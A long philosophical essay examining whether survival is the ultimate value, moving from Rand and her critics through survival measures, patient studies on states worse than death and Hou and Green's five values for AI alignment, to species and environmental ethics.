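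This gives her a reason to condemn the successful dictator, but she now has to explain why his life is not proper to a rational being. Huemer considers three kinds of answer. If she says it is improper because it will get him killed, she is using continued existence as the standard again, and the claim may be false. If she appeals to some other standard, such as justice, then survival is not the standard of all values. If she says it is improper because human beings should not live like that, she has only repeated her claim.

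Moen thinks Rand gets from one meaning to the other through an ambiguity in "man must live as man". In one sense this is obviously true, since anyone who tried to live like a snail would soon die. But she uses it to mean that some of the lives people can live are better than others, and the obvious sense doesn't support that claim.

Binswanger gives the best defence of the phrase by comparing the standard of man's life with the standard of human health. A woman who wants to be healthy needs to know what is healthy for human beings in general, because she cannot foresee everything that will happen to her own body. Similarly, people cannot foresee all the effects of their choices, so they need general principles about how human beings survive. He says that if they could see the whole future, they could do whatever was best for their lives without such a standard.

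The comparison explains how a general standard could serve one person's survival without adding a second goal. But it also means that a person should set the standard aside when he has better information about his own case. Penicillin is good for people with certain infections, but a patient who is allergic to it should not take it. Similarly, if honesty is a general rule for staying alive, a man with excellent evidence that one lie will save his life should tell it. Binswanger would not want to say that a thief with excellent evidence that nobody will catch him should steal.

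He also argues against the thief that every human being has the same basic means of survival, so the same fundamental principles must apply to all of them, and that stealing works only if other people produce things to steal. The thief's need to stay alive does not imply that fundamental principles must work for everyone, though perhaps they must. If the thief accepts that requirement, he is accepting a standard of fairness as well.

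Other readers think that Rand's ultimate value is happiness in Aristotle's sense, a life of emotional fulfilment in worthwhile goals and activities, rather than bare survival. Check Your Premises recounts that Douglas Den Uyl and Douglas Rasmussen took part in the exchange that Nozick's article started, and the Stanford Encyclopedia lists their 1978 contribution among these interpretations. On this reading, virtue is part of a happy life and not just a way to make it longer. This fits the novels better, and it explains why a hero might reasonably risk her life and why Mao's long life is no evidence that he lived well.

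Defenders of this interpretation have to say which goals are worthwhile. The earlier version of the encyclopedia entry objects that they cannot define happiness partly in terms of virtue and then use happiness to decide what is virtuous. It also reports the philosopher Eric Mack's objection that someone could regard survival as a means to a life devoted to God, the common good or the environment. Rand could exclude such lives fairly easily if she had shown that survival was the only final value. If the kind of life matters as well, she needs another argument against them.

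### Moen's alternative

Moen accepts Rand's claims that life makes values possible, that living things have to pursue values to stay alive, and that values exist only in relation to living agents. He thinks these observations are important, but that even together they do not make life the ultimate value.

He gives that place to happiness. It is rational to choose to live, he says, if and only if one has reason to expect more happiness than unhappiness. He also thinks that happiness avoids the problem of the choice to live. Nobody decides that joy is better than agony. People simply find that it is, so even a suicide bomber has a reason to care about how his life goes, as long as he can feel the difference. (This does not explain why he should care about his victims.)

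Moen still finds a use for Rand's standard. Rand says happiness can be the purpose of ethics but not its standard, and he takes this to mean that people become happy by aiming at something else. A jogger who wants to be healthy does better to think about getting to the top of the hill. Similarly, someone who organises her life around staying alive and active may end up happier than someone who keeps asking what would feel pleasant.

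One good reason not to treat present feelings as a guide to future happiness is that feelings partly depend on beliefs and can change with them. Moen imagines a man who grew up thinking that homosexuality is disgraceful and learns that his best friend is gay. If he follows his disgust, he may lose the friend. If he reconsiders the belief, the disgust may fade and the friendship survive. This is not yet a reason to use survival as the guide. Moen says that whether aiming at life makes people happier is a psychological question, and he offers no measurements.

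Even if following the standard of life usually makes people happy, Moen's own examples of the prisoner and the patient are exceptions. If the standard is only a method for becoming happy, people should abandon it when they know that following it will make them miserable. Survival would then be an instrumental value and a useful rule, which is much less than Rand wanted.

Moen's emotional robot also makes it hard for him to keep everything he accepts from Rand. The robot does not have to do anything to continue existing, so by her definition it is not alive, yet he says its house has value for it. He should probably say that values exist for beings that can feel, whether or not they are alive. Rand would object that a tree feels nothing and still needs water. One could agree with her that drought is bad for the tree and with Moen that it doesn't matter to the tree.

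The defensible part of Rand's argument is the idea that nothing can be good or bad for a thing that has nothing at stake. Splitting a stone doesn't harm it, but drought harms a tree and a kick harms a dog. Leaving imaginary robots aside, perhaps only living things can be harmed, and death is usually among the worst harms because it deprives them of whatever else they might have had. But the kick is bad for the dog even if it doesn't shorten the dog's life.

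## Sorting motives into aids and obstacles

Suppose someone claims that a love of music helps people survive because it calms them and brings them friends. A study then finds that musicians die younger than other people, and he replies that for musicians the love of music must be an obstacle to survival. If musicians had lived longer, he would have taken that as confirmation. Because he decides whether the motive is an aid or an obstacle after seeing the result, no result can count against his claim.

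The general argument's third premise is that every motive either aids or obstructs survival, and its conclusion is that people should keep the motives that aid survival and correct those that obstruct it. To follow this advice, a person must choose a measure of a motive's effect on survival before she labels any motive. If she waits to see how long she lives, it will be too late to act on the labels.

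### A measure fixed in advance

One reasonable measure is the number of years a person can expect to live if she keeps the motive, minus the number she can expect if she loses it:

effect on survival = E(years left | keeps the motive) − E(years left | loses the motive)

The motive is an aid if the result is positive and an obstacle if it is negative. A small difference, such as less than a month either way, counts as no effect.

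She also has to decide what would replace the motive. If the woman who loves music lost interest in it, she might go to bed earlier, which could make her records look like an obstacle, or she might take up motorcycling, which could make them look like an aid. The fairest comparison is with whatever she would most probably do instead.

The time span matters just as much. Suppose an operation kills 5 per cent of patients but lowers the survivors' risk of dying from 4 per cent a year to 2 per cent. A patient's chance of being alive after one year is 93.1 per cent (0.95 × 0.98) with surgery and 96 per cent without it.

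| Time after the decision | Alive with surgery | Alive without surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the operation | 95.0% | 100% |
| 1 year | 93.1% | 96.0% |
| 2 years | 91.2% | 92.2% |
| 3 years | 89.4% | 88.5% |
| 10 years | 77.6% | 66.5% |

Her wish to have the operation is therefore an obstacle to being alive next year and an aid to being alive in ten years. The curves cross after about two and a half years. If the yearly risks never changed, someone with a 2 per cent risk could expect about 50 more years and someone with a 4 per cent risk about 25. The operation would then give her an expected 0.95 × 50 = 47.5 years, against 25 without it. (Real risks rise with age, so both figures are too high.)

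In the crude version of the survival claim, an agent does whatever makes her most likely to be alive at a chosen date. This patient can't apply it until somebody chooses the date. If her daughter is getting married in six months, she may sensibly postpone the operation until after the wedding, but then six months matters to her because of the wedding.

Counting expected years avoids the need to pick a date, but it can give odd results. Suppose a treatment kills nine patients in ten the same day and gives the tenth another 60 years, while an untreated patient lives exactly five. The measure favours the treatment because it offers six expected years. A patient could understand what survival is and still refuse, because wanting to survive doesn't settle how to weigh a probable early death against a small chance of a very long life. Expected years is still the least arbitrary measure available,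 and the cases below use it.

### Four hard cases

For most listeners, nobody knows whether a love of music lengthens or shortens life. It could help a lonely student who joins a choir and harm a drummer who drives home exhausted at four in the morning. A small average effect would be extremely hard to detect. If lifespans have a standard deviation of 15 years, researchers would need to follow about half a million music lovers and half a million other people until they died to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-month difference with the usual statistical test. They also could not assign the love of music at random, so differences in income or temperament might explain the result. A defender may be confident that music has some effect on survival, but he can't say whether it is an aid or an obstacle.

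Deliberate childlessness is easier to classify, though probably not in the way a defender expects. The large study mentioned earlier linked having more children with a shorter life in women but not in men. It did not compare people who had chosen to be childless with everyone else, and an association does not show a cause, but it suggests that wanting no children is an aid to survival for some women and makes little difference to men. A defender who thinks the childless are neglecting life's basic goal has to count descendants instead of years, and he must then count descendants for every motive. If he judges a woman's smoking by its effect on her lifespan and her contraception by its effect on her lineage, he is using two different measures.

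A rescuer's willingness to risk his life is easier to classify. A man with 40 expected years left sees a stranger's child in a river, and he has a 10 per cent chance of drowning if he goes in. Going in would reduce his expected remaining life by four years, so by this measure his wish to save the child is an obstacle. The child's years don't count unless the defender extends the goal beyond the rescuer's own survival.

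A woman with advanced lung disease who refuses a ventilator that would keep her alive for another year is also acting against her survival. The choice of time span hardly changes this, since refusing makes her more likely to be dead at every date within that year and makes no difference afterwards. The two-way sorting therefore clearly classes her wish as an obstacle. It implies that she should correct the wish and accept the ventilator, but she could reasonably ask for a reason to do so.

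### Costs that are repaid later

A defender can reply that some motives only seem to threaten survival because we are looking at their immediate risks and not at their later effects. The operation, for example, exposes the patient to a 5 per cent risk at once but lowers her risk every year afterwards.

The reply gives a definite condition. If a person has L expected years without taking a risk r of immediate death, and L′ expected years after surviving it, the risk pays for itself only if

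(1 − r) × L′ > L

The patient needs L′ to be more than 25/0.95, or about 26.3 years, and she gets 50. The man at the river needs more than 40/0.9, or about 44.4 years, so the rescue would have to add more than 4.4 years to his life, perhaps because grateful neighbours look after him when he is old. That is possible but a lot to expect, and the defender has to show that it happens. If the man is certain to drown, he cannot receive any later benefit.

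The defender might do better to consider the man's general readiness to help rather than this one rescue. People who help others often get help in return. Suppose such readiness adds two years to an average life through favours and friendship, and takes away six months through rescues that go wrong. It would be an aid to survival, even though some people would die because of it. This claim is reasonable, and researchers could in principle test it by comparing the lifespans of more and less helpful people.

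The man on the riverbank is still a problem for this view. If nobody is watching and survival is his only final goal, he should walk away and keep his reputation for helpfulness. A defender can reply that people cannot switch a generous character on and off at will, and that a man who tried would lose its benefits. That may well be true, but then he really cares about other people, and he will act on a final goal other than his own survival.

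The reply does not account for the woman who refuses the ventilator. A defender could say that her refusal spares her family expense and grief, but sparing them does not lengthen her life.

### Motives that make no difference

Some motives seem to have no effect on survival. A woman has a green mug and a blue one of the same size and weight, and she prefers the green one. She wants her brother to scatter her ashes at sea. She also hopes that people will still speak her grandparents' language in two hundred years, although she does not speak it and does nothing to promote it.

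Binswanger's argument that every pursuit uses time and energy does not apply to the mugs, because drinking from either takes the same effort. A defender might suggest that getting the mug she likes reduces her stress and so protects her heart. The mug is an aid if he has measured this, but if he assumes it because he thinks every motive must have some effect, he is relying on the premise he is supposed to defend.

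He could also drop the one-month margin and count any difference, even a millionth of a second. Every motive might then have some effect, since moving an arm slightly to the left could someday change which car a person meets at a junction. But nobody could find out whether choosing the green mug had a good or bad effect, so the labels would give no guidance. If the margin is large enough to measure, people can apply the labels, but many motives will get neither.

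The sensible response is to weaken the third premise, so that people correct only the motives that measurably shorten their lives. Smokers would still have a reason to stop. But if the brother has a reason to hire a boat and scatter the ashes as his sister wished, it does not come from her survival, and it comes from his own only if the trip happens to be good for him.

### Priority over other goods

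People who agree about a motive's effect on survival still have to decide how much that effect matters. One answer is to give survival lexical priority, so that any gain in survival, however small, outweighs any gain in anything else. The name comes from dictionary order, where the second letter affects the order only of words that share the first. Pleasure or friendship would likewise matter only when two acts were exactly equally safe.

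Suppose that driving to her sister's wedding would add one in a million to a woman's risk of dying that day. If survival has lexical priority, she should stay at home, however close the sisters are. Since two acts hardly ever carry exactly the same risk, her love for her sister would hardly ever decide anything. (It might even be too dangerous to go out for music lessons.)

A defender could ignore small risks, such as those below one in ten thousand. That would let the woman go to the wedding, but someone who took a thousand risks just under the limit would have about a 9.5 per cent chance of dying from one of them. The limit would also allow a risk of 0.9 in ten thousand for a better cup of coffee and forbid a risk of 1.1 in ten thousand to save a child's sight. It would be more natural to consider what each risk is for.

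But asking this means weighing survival against other goods, so the defender gives up his first premise. If the wedding mattered only because social occasions help people live longer, the risk calculation would already include that benefit, and there would be nothing left to weigh. Any value the wedding still has after we count all its effects on survival must come from another source. The wedding may have final value, or it may be a means to something else that does, such as happiness, and in both cases survival is not the only thing with final value.

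Lexical priority does not make the first premise strictly true either, because the goods that break ties must also have some value. It only means that those goods almost never affect what a person does.

### What people say they would give up

Asking people when they would rather be dead gives some evidence about what they want. In *States worse than death among hospitalized patients with serious illnesses* (2016), Emily Rubin, Anna Buehler and Scott Halpern surveyed 180 patients at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania who had conditions such as advanced cancer, heart failure and severe lung disease. The patients rated various states on a five-point scale from "worse than death" to "much better than death". According to HealthExec's *Survey asks seriously ill patients*, 68.9 per cent rated bowel and bladder incontinence as equal to or worse than death, 67.2 per cent rated needing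 a breathing tube to live that way, and 53.9 per cent rated needing care around the clock that way. More than 70 per cent rated living in a wheelchair as somewhat or much better than death.

These percentages combine "equal" with "worse", but even "equal" is a strange answer from someone who wants above all to stay alive. In *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, a post for the University of Pennsylvania's health economics centre, CHIBE, Rubin warns against taking the answers literally. When people hear about one disability, they tend to focus on it and forget the rest of life. Most of the patients were not in the states they were rating, and people often adapt to things they once thought unbearable. A patient may also endure such a state for her family's sake.

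Health economists get more exact answers with a method called the time trade-off. *What Makes the Time Tradeoff Tick?* (Stalmeier and Roudijk, 2024) gives the example of a person who finds seven years in good health and ten years in a wheelchair equally good. She would give up three years of life to avoid the wheelchair, so a year in it is worth 0.7 of a healthy year to her. Someone who cared only about living longer would not give up any time to avoid it.

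The method can also give values below zero. People who think a state is worse than death imagine some healthy years before it begins, and say how many of those they would give up to avoid it. A value of −1 means all of them. Garratt, Stavem and colleagues (2024), in *EQ-5D-5L value set for Norway*, used this method in interviews with 1,237 adults, who valued ten states each. They then estimated values for all 3,125 combinations of problems with mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety or depression, and 333 of these combinations, or 10.7 per cent, were below zero. The worst state was valued at −0.453, which corresponds to giving up about 45 per cent of the healthy years as well as all the years in that state. In Britain, Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2026), in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, applied the method to a representative sample of adults. According to a summary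 by ISPOR, a professional society for health economics, 1,200 people took part in 2023 and the worst state had a value of −0.567.

How much life is left also affects the answers. *Does context matter?*, an experiment in which people chose between descriptions of health, compared ordinary descriptions with a scenario in which the person had three months to live and little support. In that scenario, the share of health states that came out worse than death rose from 12.2 to 24.6 per cent in the United Kingdom, from 15.5 to 32.5 per cent in Australia and from 5.3 to 14.7 per cent in Ireland. Rubin and her colleagues mention contrary evidence that some people choose more aggressive treatment as death approaches. People's choices near death may differ from what they say when they are only imagining it.

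Many people refuse to trade any years of life for better health, and a defender of survival can reasonably cite them. A methods review, *Time trade-off*, reports an average of 57 per cent across earlier studies and remarks that for some people the value of life "approaches infinity". But refusing to give up years to avoid a mild illness tells us little about what the same person would do to avoid a severe one. In an online survey about mental illness, *What utility scores do mental health service users … attribute to different health states?*, 20 per cent of participants gave up no time to avoid medication side effects. Only 5 per cent gave up none to avoid psychosis, and 49 per cent gave up the maximum of ten years. Five of the roughly 120 participants refused every trade, as people who gave survival lexical priority would.

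Their refusals may not show that they want survival for its own sake, either. In *Reporting and valuing one's own health*, researchers asked patients with chronic conditions to think aloud as they answered. Some refused to trade because they wanted to see their children grow up or because others depended on them. One, who had children and grandchildren, said that giving up years for better health would be "very egoistic". For these patients, survival was at least partly a means. *Impact of caregiver and parenting status on time trade-off and standard gamble*, which compared caregivers with other people, fits this explanation. In one of its studies, 7 of 30 caregivers would trade time to avoid a particular health state, compared with 23 of 50 others, although the groups were small and few of the differences across states were statistically significant.

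Concern for family can also make people more willing to die. For *“It Is Better For Me To Die Than To Be Disgraced”*, Essel, Akweongo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 28 people in Ghana. The interviewees' reasons for preferring death to some states of health included sparing their families the expense.

Stalmeier and Roudijk offer another explanation for refusals. They suggest that the exercise makes people think about death, and that those with stronger psychological defences against such thoughts, including high self-esteem and religious faith, trade fewer years. About 87 per cent of the published results they checked were in the direction they predicted, but they made these checks after the results were known and kept no systematic record of some of their searches. If they are right, some refusals come from a need to keep death out of mind and are weak evidence of how the person ranks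 survival against other goods. Other refusals may be protests against the exercise itself. *New findings from the time trade-off for income approach* asked people to exchange years of life for income and also had many participants who would not trade, but its results did not show how many of them were protesting.

Even people who say they prefer a longer life would usually give up some of it for better health. In *"Married with children"*, a study of how family affects these preferences, 599 respondents preferred a shorter life in perfect health and 468 preferred a longer life in imperfect health. Those who preferred the shorter life were willing to give up an average of 6.00 years to avoid the worst of three health states, and those who preferred the longer life were willing to give up 5.15.

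All these answers are hypothetical, and averages can hide people who would accept anything to stay alive. The answers are still strong evidence against the psychological claim that everyone ultimately wants only to survive, since many people say they want something else more. They do not refute the claim that people ought to put survival first, because a defender can say that the patients in Pennsylvania were wrong. The defender would then need a reason why a woman who has thought carefully about life on a ventilator ought to want it. That reason is hard to find, because she is the one who would have to endure another year, and she does not want it.

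### Hou and Green's five values

A different way to keep survival at the foundation is to put other values beside it. Hou and Green (2023), in *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment*, were looking for values that AI systems should respect, and they proposed five on the basis of what human beings need in order to exist:

- survival, which requires food, shelter, health and protection from disasters
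- sustainable intergenerational existence, which requires children and an environment they can live in
- society, because people cannot raise children, treat illness or supply themselves alone
- education, because each generation has to replace the skilled people who die
- truth, or at least beliefs true enough to keep people from drinking poison or walking off cliffs

The five values apply to groups. Hou and Green say that people can die in war to protect others and that not everyone has to have children, as long as humanity as a whole continues. On their account, the rescuer and the childless woman don't have to correct anything, which is much more believable than the result the individual measure gives.

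They defend each value by supposing that people pursued its opposite. If humanity valued extinction and achieved it, there would be no one left to value anything, and they call this a contradiction because it means "valuing non-valuing". But people can consistently wish for something that would end all wishing. The members of a chess club can vote to dissolve it without inconsistency, even though there will then be no club to vote. There are better reasons to think extinction would be terrible. The argument also moves too quickly from rejecting a value to pursuing its opposite. Someone who denies that education is a foundational value does not have to seek ignorance, since she may think education is useful for some other purpose.

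Hou and Green admit that they could shorten their list from five values to three by merging survival now with survival in the long term, and society now with education, which keeps society going. They keep these values separate because surviving today is very different from surviving for a thousand years. They also ask whether "survive" could cover the whole list, since each value implies the others. The philosopher Hans Jonas's principle that humanity must exist is similar, and evolutionary theory might suggest the single rule "do not go extinct". Hou and Green reply that one rule would hide the other values that people need to make sense of it.

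That is a good practical reason for a longer list, since a government that knew only that it should prevent extinction might not think of schools. But it does not show that the other four have final value. Hou and Green ground all five in human survival and argue for society, education and truth by showing that people would die without them, which makes these look like means. They answer that each value depends on the others, so survival needs truth as much as truth needs survival. But mutual dependence does not show that each has final value, just as a farmer and a baker can depend on each other for bread and wheat without either valuing the other for his own sake.

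Suppose an astronomer could spend her life finding out how a distant galaxy formed, and the answer will never help anybody live longer. If truth matters only because humanity would die out without enough of it, she has no reason to prefer the right answer to an equally harmless wrong one. If she does have a reason, truth has some value that does not come from survival. Hou and Green say that, on a more generous reading, their values are also the foundation of human flourishing, which leaves room for her work. They add that survival must come before flourishing. That is plainly true if it means that the dead cannot flourish. But if it means that humanity should accept any loss of flourishing for the slightest reduction in extinction risk, it gives survival the same lexical priority that kept the woman at home on her sister's wedding day.

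## Survival of the individual, the species or nature

Anyone who makes survival basic has to say whose survival, because a person can die while humanity carries on, and humanity could die out while other life carried on. On the individual outlook, each living thing's own survival is basic for that thing. On the species outlook, the survival of a species matters most, which for human beings means the survival of humanity. On the nature-centred outlook, the lasting health of an ecosystem, or of life on Earth as a whole, matters most.

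People who hold one of these outlooks can value the other two levels as means, or see parts of them as obstacles. A woman who puts her own life first needs farmers and doctors, and insects to pollinate her crops. Someone competing with her for the last seat in a lifeboat is an obstacle, and so is a swamp full of mosquitoes that carry malaria. Someone who puts humanity first may value the same woman as a parent or an engineer, but will see her as an obstacle if she is about to release a deadly virus. Someone who puts a kelp forest first will value sea otters, because they eat the urchins that eat the kelp, and would have seen the fur hunters who once killed the otters as an obstacle.

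Three cases show how much the outlooks differ. In the first, a thirty-year-old woman on a sinking ship gives her place in a lifeboat to a stranger of the same age and drowns. In the second, an epidemic kills seven billion of the world's eight billion people, and a rainforest they had been clearing grows back. In the third, all human beings die, and a million years later the Earth has many more species than it would have had with people on it.

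| Case | The individual's survival is basic | The species' survival is basic | Nature's survival is basic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman gives up her lifeboat place | She should have kept it, though her choice is good for the stranger | It makes no difference, since humanity continues either way | It makes no difference |
| An epidemic kills seven people in eight and a rainforest recovers | A disaster for those who die | Acceptable if the remaining billion can carry on safely | Good |
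| Humanity dies out and other life becomes richer | A disaster for the last people | The worst possible outcome | Good |

In the individual outlook, the epidemic is bad because people die in it. An equal fall in population would not be bad if it came from couples having fewer children, since that need not shorten anyone's life. Even extinction would not be bad if the last generation chose to have no children and died of old age. Most people would see the end of humanity as a loss beyond the deaths themselves, but the individual outlook cannot account for that loss.

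Judgments based on nature's survival depend on what it means for nature to survive. Bacteria would survive almost anything people could do, and life outlasted the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. If nature survived as long as anything stayed alive, it would matter very little whether the rainforest grew back. Nature-centred writers therefore care about how rich or healthy nature is, as well as whether it continues.

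### The species as a standard

Philippa Foot's *Natural Goodness* (2001) and Michael Thompson's *Life and Action* (2008) treat the species as the standard for judging the individual, without claiming that the species' survival is all that matters. Following Aristotle, they say that a living thing does well when it lives in the way characteristic of its species. An oak should have deep roots because it has a tall, heavy trunk to hold up. A wolf that eats the kill but never joins the hunt has something wrong with it, however well fed it is.

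These standards can hold for a species even when most of its members don't meet them. Thompson points out that "the mayfly breeds shortly before it dies" is true, although most mayflies die long before they can breed. The sentence describes how a mayfly's life goes when nothing interferes with it.

This view explains some things that individual survival cannot. The philosopher Peter Geach wrote that "men need virtues as bees need stings". A worker honeybee usually dies if it stings a mammal, so its readiness to sting makes it less likely to survive, but a colony whose bees would not sting would soon lose its honey. It would be odd to call a bee better for refusing. Foot thinks that virtues are good in human beings in a similar way, but she does not derive duties directly from biology. She counts reproduction, along with development and self-maintenance, among the ends of living things, but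 she denies that people who choose to be childless have necessarily chosen badly, since a human life can contain other goods.

### The rabbit with wings

Ho (2017), in *Survival is the Ultimate End*, agrees with Foot and Thompson that every living thing has an ultimate end, but argues that this end is survival alone. He imagines that a rabbit called Mrs Muff grows wings. She can now escape predators and find food more quickly, so she is doing better than before. But rabbits do not have wings, so by the standard of her species she is defective.

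A defender of the species view could revise the standard for rabbits, or decide that Mrs Muff now belongs to a new species. Ho replies that we would consider either change only because we had already noticed that the wings were good for her. In his view, people first judge that particular animals are flourishing and then build a picture of the species from those judgements, so the picture cannot explain why the judgements are true.

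Ho (2017), in *A Defense of Egoism*, adds a more realistic example, a rabbit that escapes more often because it can run at 31 miles an hour, when the standard for rabbits only goes up to 30. He also considers the objection that a rabbit with wings is impossible. He replies that, as far as we know, a rabbit born with three legs cannot grow a fourth, yet the species view implies that it ought to have four. If impossibility were a reason to dismiss the wings, it would also be a reason to dismiss the fourth leg.

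Thompson's deeper reply is that nobody can describe an organism without referring to its kind. When a bacterium divides, it has reproduced, but when a cell in a human embryo divides, the embryo has grown. We can tell which has happened only if we know what sort of life the dividing cell belongs to. If Thompson is right, we cannot see that Mrs Muff is flourishing before we have some idea of what a rabbit is, because without it we would not know what we were looking at.

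Ho replies briefly that the objection seems to fail because we easily understand the example of the wings. This is too quick, because our understanding relies on knowing what rabbits are like and having seen wings on birds. But even if Thompson is right about description, it does not follow that the kind decides what is good. We call a woman tall by comparing her with other people, and that does not make average height the best height for her. If wings keep Mrs Muff away from foxes, it is hard to see why she would be better off without them.

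But the example doesn't support survival over other ends. Suppose Mrs Muff's wings made her no safer but let her raise twice as many young. Foot could accept that Mrs Muff was doing better, and give up the idea that a rabbit must have a particular shape, while still counting reproduction among a rabbit's ends. To show that survival is the only end, Ho needs a separate argument against counting reproduction and helping others as ends.

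### One organism in an empty universe

Ho imagines an empty universe in which a single living thing without feelings comes into existence. It belongs to no species, because there is nothing to compare it with, and there is nobody for it to help. He thinks it must still have survival as an end, simply because it is alive.

He then adds things to the universe one at a time. A speck of dust appears light years away, then a planet, and then a vast mechanical structure that the organism happens to be well suited to serve. Later a second organism appears, at first trillions of light years away and then right beside the first. Ho says the first organism does not acquire a new end at any of these stages. Facts outside a living thing affect how it can survive and for how long, but not what its end is.

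Ho uses this against both the species view and the view that organisms should serve their ecosystems. Animals might have bred and cooperated in completely different ways. Offspring might have come out of a black hole, or a rabbit out of a cockroach. Ho finds it implausible that an organism's ultimate end should depend on such accidents. He adds that a lifeless part could serve an ecosystem just as well as a living one, so serving an ecosystem has nothing to do with being alive.

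The empty universe makes Ho's conclusion look stronger than it is. A castaway with nobody around to be kind to may still have reason to be kind if somebody washes ashore. An organism could likewise always have the end of helping any companions it has. A companion's arrival would change what that end required, but not the end itself. Ho accepts the same sort of dependence for survival, since what an organism must do to survive also varies with its surroundings.

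Reproduction is even harder to exclude, because the ability to reproduce can be a fact about the organism itself. A bacterium needs no mate and can divide wherever it has enough food, which it also needs to survive. Ho admits it is somewhat plausible that an organism equipped to reproduce has reproduction as an end, but he thinks having the equipment does not establish this with much confidence. He may be right, but if he rejects the bacterium's reproduction as an end because it depends on outside facts, he must reject its survival too.

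### Survival without a fixed form

Ho also has an unusual idea of survival. He means the activity of a whole living body in keeping itself going, which he calls self-sustenance, and he treats growth as one form of it. A heart serves this activity by pumping blood, and digestion serves it by providing energy. He does not mean health, a long life or bare subsistence. Suppose somebody removed Mrs Muff's legs, ears, eyes and everything else she could live without, leaving a helpless lump of flesh. If survival meant only the least activity that keeps an animal alive, growing one more cell would not be part of surviving, which Ho thinks is absurd.

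Self-sustenance can take any shape. Mrs Muff might have a thousand legs, or a million, and there is no best state for her to reach. Ho concludes that there is also no point at which she should start to decline, and that it would be better for her to live forever if she can find a way.

This account avoids some of the objections to Rand, but it makes survival a poor guide. Ho says that no theory can determine whether an organism should live for one second or a million years, or whether Mrs Muff should have wings or a second heart if she cannot have both. We have to consider what is possible and judge intuitively which option is best. But two people who agree that survival is the only end may have different intuitions, and they cannot settle the dispute by appealing to that end. Moen's patient had to choose between two good years and a slightly longer life full of nausea. Ho can recommend the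 two good years, but only because they seem better to him, not because they contain more survival.

Ho (2017), in *Well-being is Survival*, says that happiness, friendship and art are good for people to the extent that they help them survive. He treats morality the same way. In *Survival is the Ultimate End*, he says killing is generally wrong because most killers would suffer terror, trauma and probably retaliation. If people could stay alive only by killing and eating one another, a rule in favour of doing so would be plausible. This is consistent with his theory, but the objection to murder should rest on the victim's loss of her life, which does not depend on whether the murderer suffers.

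It is also unclear who survives on this account. Ho allows that a human being might turn into a bacterium, then an oak tree, then a human again, and survive throughout. Spinoza doubted that a Spanish poet who had forgotten his own plays was still the same man. Most people who want to live would probably agree with Spinoza and would not count becoming an oak as survival.

### Why humanity should continue

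The individual outlook gives no grounds for objecting to a painless extinction by childlessness, but Hans Jonas's ethics does. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he says that people must act so that genuine human life can continue on Earth. He allows people to risk their own lives, but not the existence of humanity. Jonas could therefore let the woman give up her lifeboat place, but he would forbid even a painless extinction. Because he requires that human life be genuine, he would also not be satisfied if humanity survived only in a degraded form.

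Jonas's model of responsibility is a newborn baby. He thinks its helplessness is enough to give the adults around it a duty. But the baby exists and will suffer if nobody feeds it, whereas people who are never born suffer nothing. Jonas accepts that they have no right to be born, and says the duty is instead to the idea of humanity. Human beings are the only creatures we know of that can take responsibility, and he thinks the world should continue to have such creatures in it.

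This gives a reason to prevent extinction only if responsibility is worth having for its own sake. A town needs a fire brigade because it has buildings that could burn, and it would be strange to put up more buildings just to keep the brigade going. If responsibility matters because there are vulnerable things to protect, the case for preserving humanity depends on what would happen to those things without us, and many of them do better in the example where other life becomes richer.

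Felis, in *Evolved Value and the Foundations of Ethical Theory*, a dissertation from 2009, takes a different route to the value of all human beings. He starts from the fitness of a single organism:

1. What is good for an organism is whatever helps it to reproduce.
2. Natural selection can extend this good to some others, such as relatives (by the reasoning behind Hamilton's rule), partners who return favours, and members of a cooperating group.
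3. It cannot extend it to everyone, because selection needs some individuals or groups to do better than others.
4. Ideas spread differently from genes. People can learn from those who are not related to them, including members of rival groups.
5. Anybody who takes part in culture may therefore come up with an idea that helps anybody else, so each participant has value for all the others.

Felis borrows a comparison between culture and the immune system, which produces antibodies at random and keeps the ones that work. Nobody knows in advance which antibody the body will need, or who will think of the next vaccine. He concludes that people should not stop others from taking part in culture, and he condemns racist and sexist practices that deny people an education.

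This is a good argument for sending every child to school, but it implies that people are valuable mainly as possible sources of ideas. A man in the last weeks of severe dementia is unlikely to produce any. Some people produce ideas that do great harm, and Felis accepts that an idea can be like an antibody that attacks its own body. The argument also does not show that a mother should put the value of strangers before her children's interests. Felis thinks that the value shared by everyone overrides private advantage, provided that any ethical theory can be justified at all. He says that this is a claim about what ought to happen, and that cultural evolution does not ensure it. His argument from one organism's fitness to the value of humanity therefore needs a moral premise.

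### The case for putting nature first

The American forester Aldo Leopold, in *A Sand County Almanac* (1949), held that an act is right when it tends to preserve the integrity, stability and beauty of the biotic community, meaning the soil, water, plants and animals of a place. As a young man he shot wolves because he thought fewer wolves would mean more deer. He later saw that where hunters had killed off the wolves, the deer multiplied, ate every bush and seedling on the mountainsides, and starved.

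The story shows that people who look only at individual animals can harm the animals they want to help. But someone who cared only about deer could learn the same lesson and protect wolves for the deer's sake. The philosopher Holmes Rolston, in *Environmental Ethics* (1988), argues that species and ecosystems also matter in their own right. He thinks of a species as a form of life that each organism carries for a while and passes on. When the last members die, more is lost than their individual lives, and he calls causing this "superkilling". Ecosystems matter to him because they keep producing new kinds of living things, which no single organism can do.

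Rolston applies this to a real conflict on San Clemente Island, off California, where feral goats were eating rare plants that grew nowhere else. Government wildlife officials asked the Navy, which ran the island, to shoot about two thousand of the goats, and animal welfare campaigners objected. Rolston sided with the plants, even though only the goats could suffer, because plenty of goats lived elsewhere and the plant species were irreplaceable.

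J. Baird Callicott, the philosopher who has done most to develop Leopold's ethic, at first took it much further. In a 1980 essay he measured the worth of the biotic community's members by the good of the community, and suggested that human beings, as omnivores, should perhaps be about twice as numerous as bears, allowing for differences in size. Human numbers would have to fall far more than in the epidemic that spared a billion people.

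Tom Regan, a defender of animal rights, called this kind of view "environmental fascism" in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983). He asked readers to imagine a choice between killing a rare wildflower and killing a human being. There are billions of human beings, so the flower might well contribute more to the integrity, stability and beauty of its community. Leopold's principle would then seem to permit killing the person. Regan thinks that individuals who can experience their own lives have rights, which nobody may override for the sake of a greater whole.

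Callicott later replied that the land ethic adds to our older duties without replacing them, because people belong to families, countries and humanity as well as to biotic communities. He offered two rules for conflicts between these duties. Duties to closer and older communities come before duties to larger and more recent ones, but stronger interests come before weaker ones. The first rule protects the person in Regan's example. The second allows a community to save an ancient forest even if some loggers lose their jobs, because the loggers can find other work and the forest would take many human lifetimes to replace.

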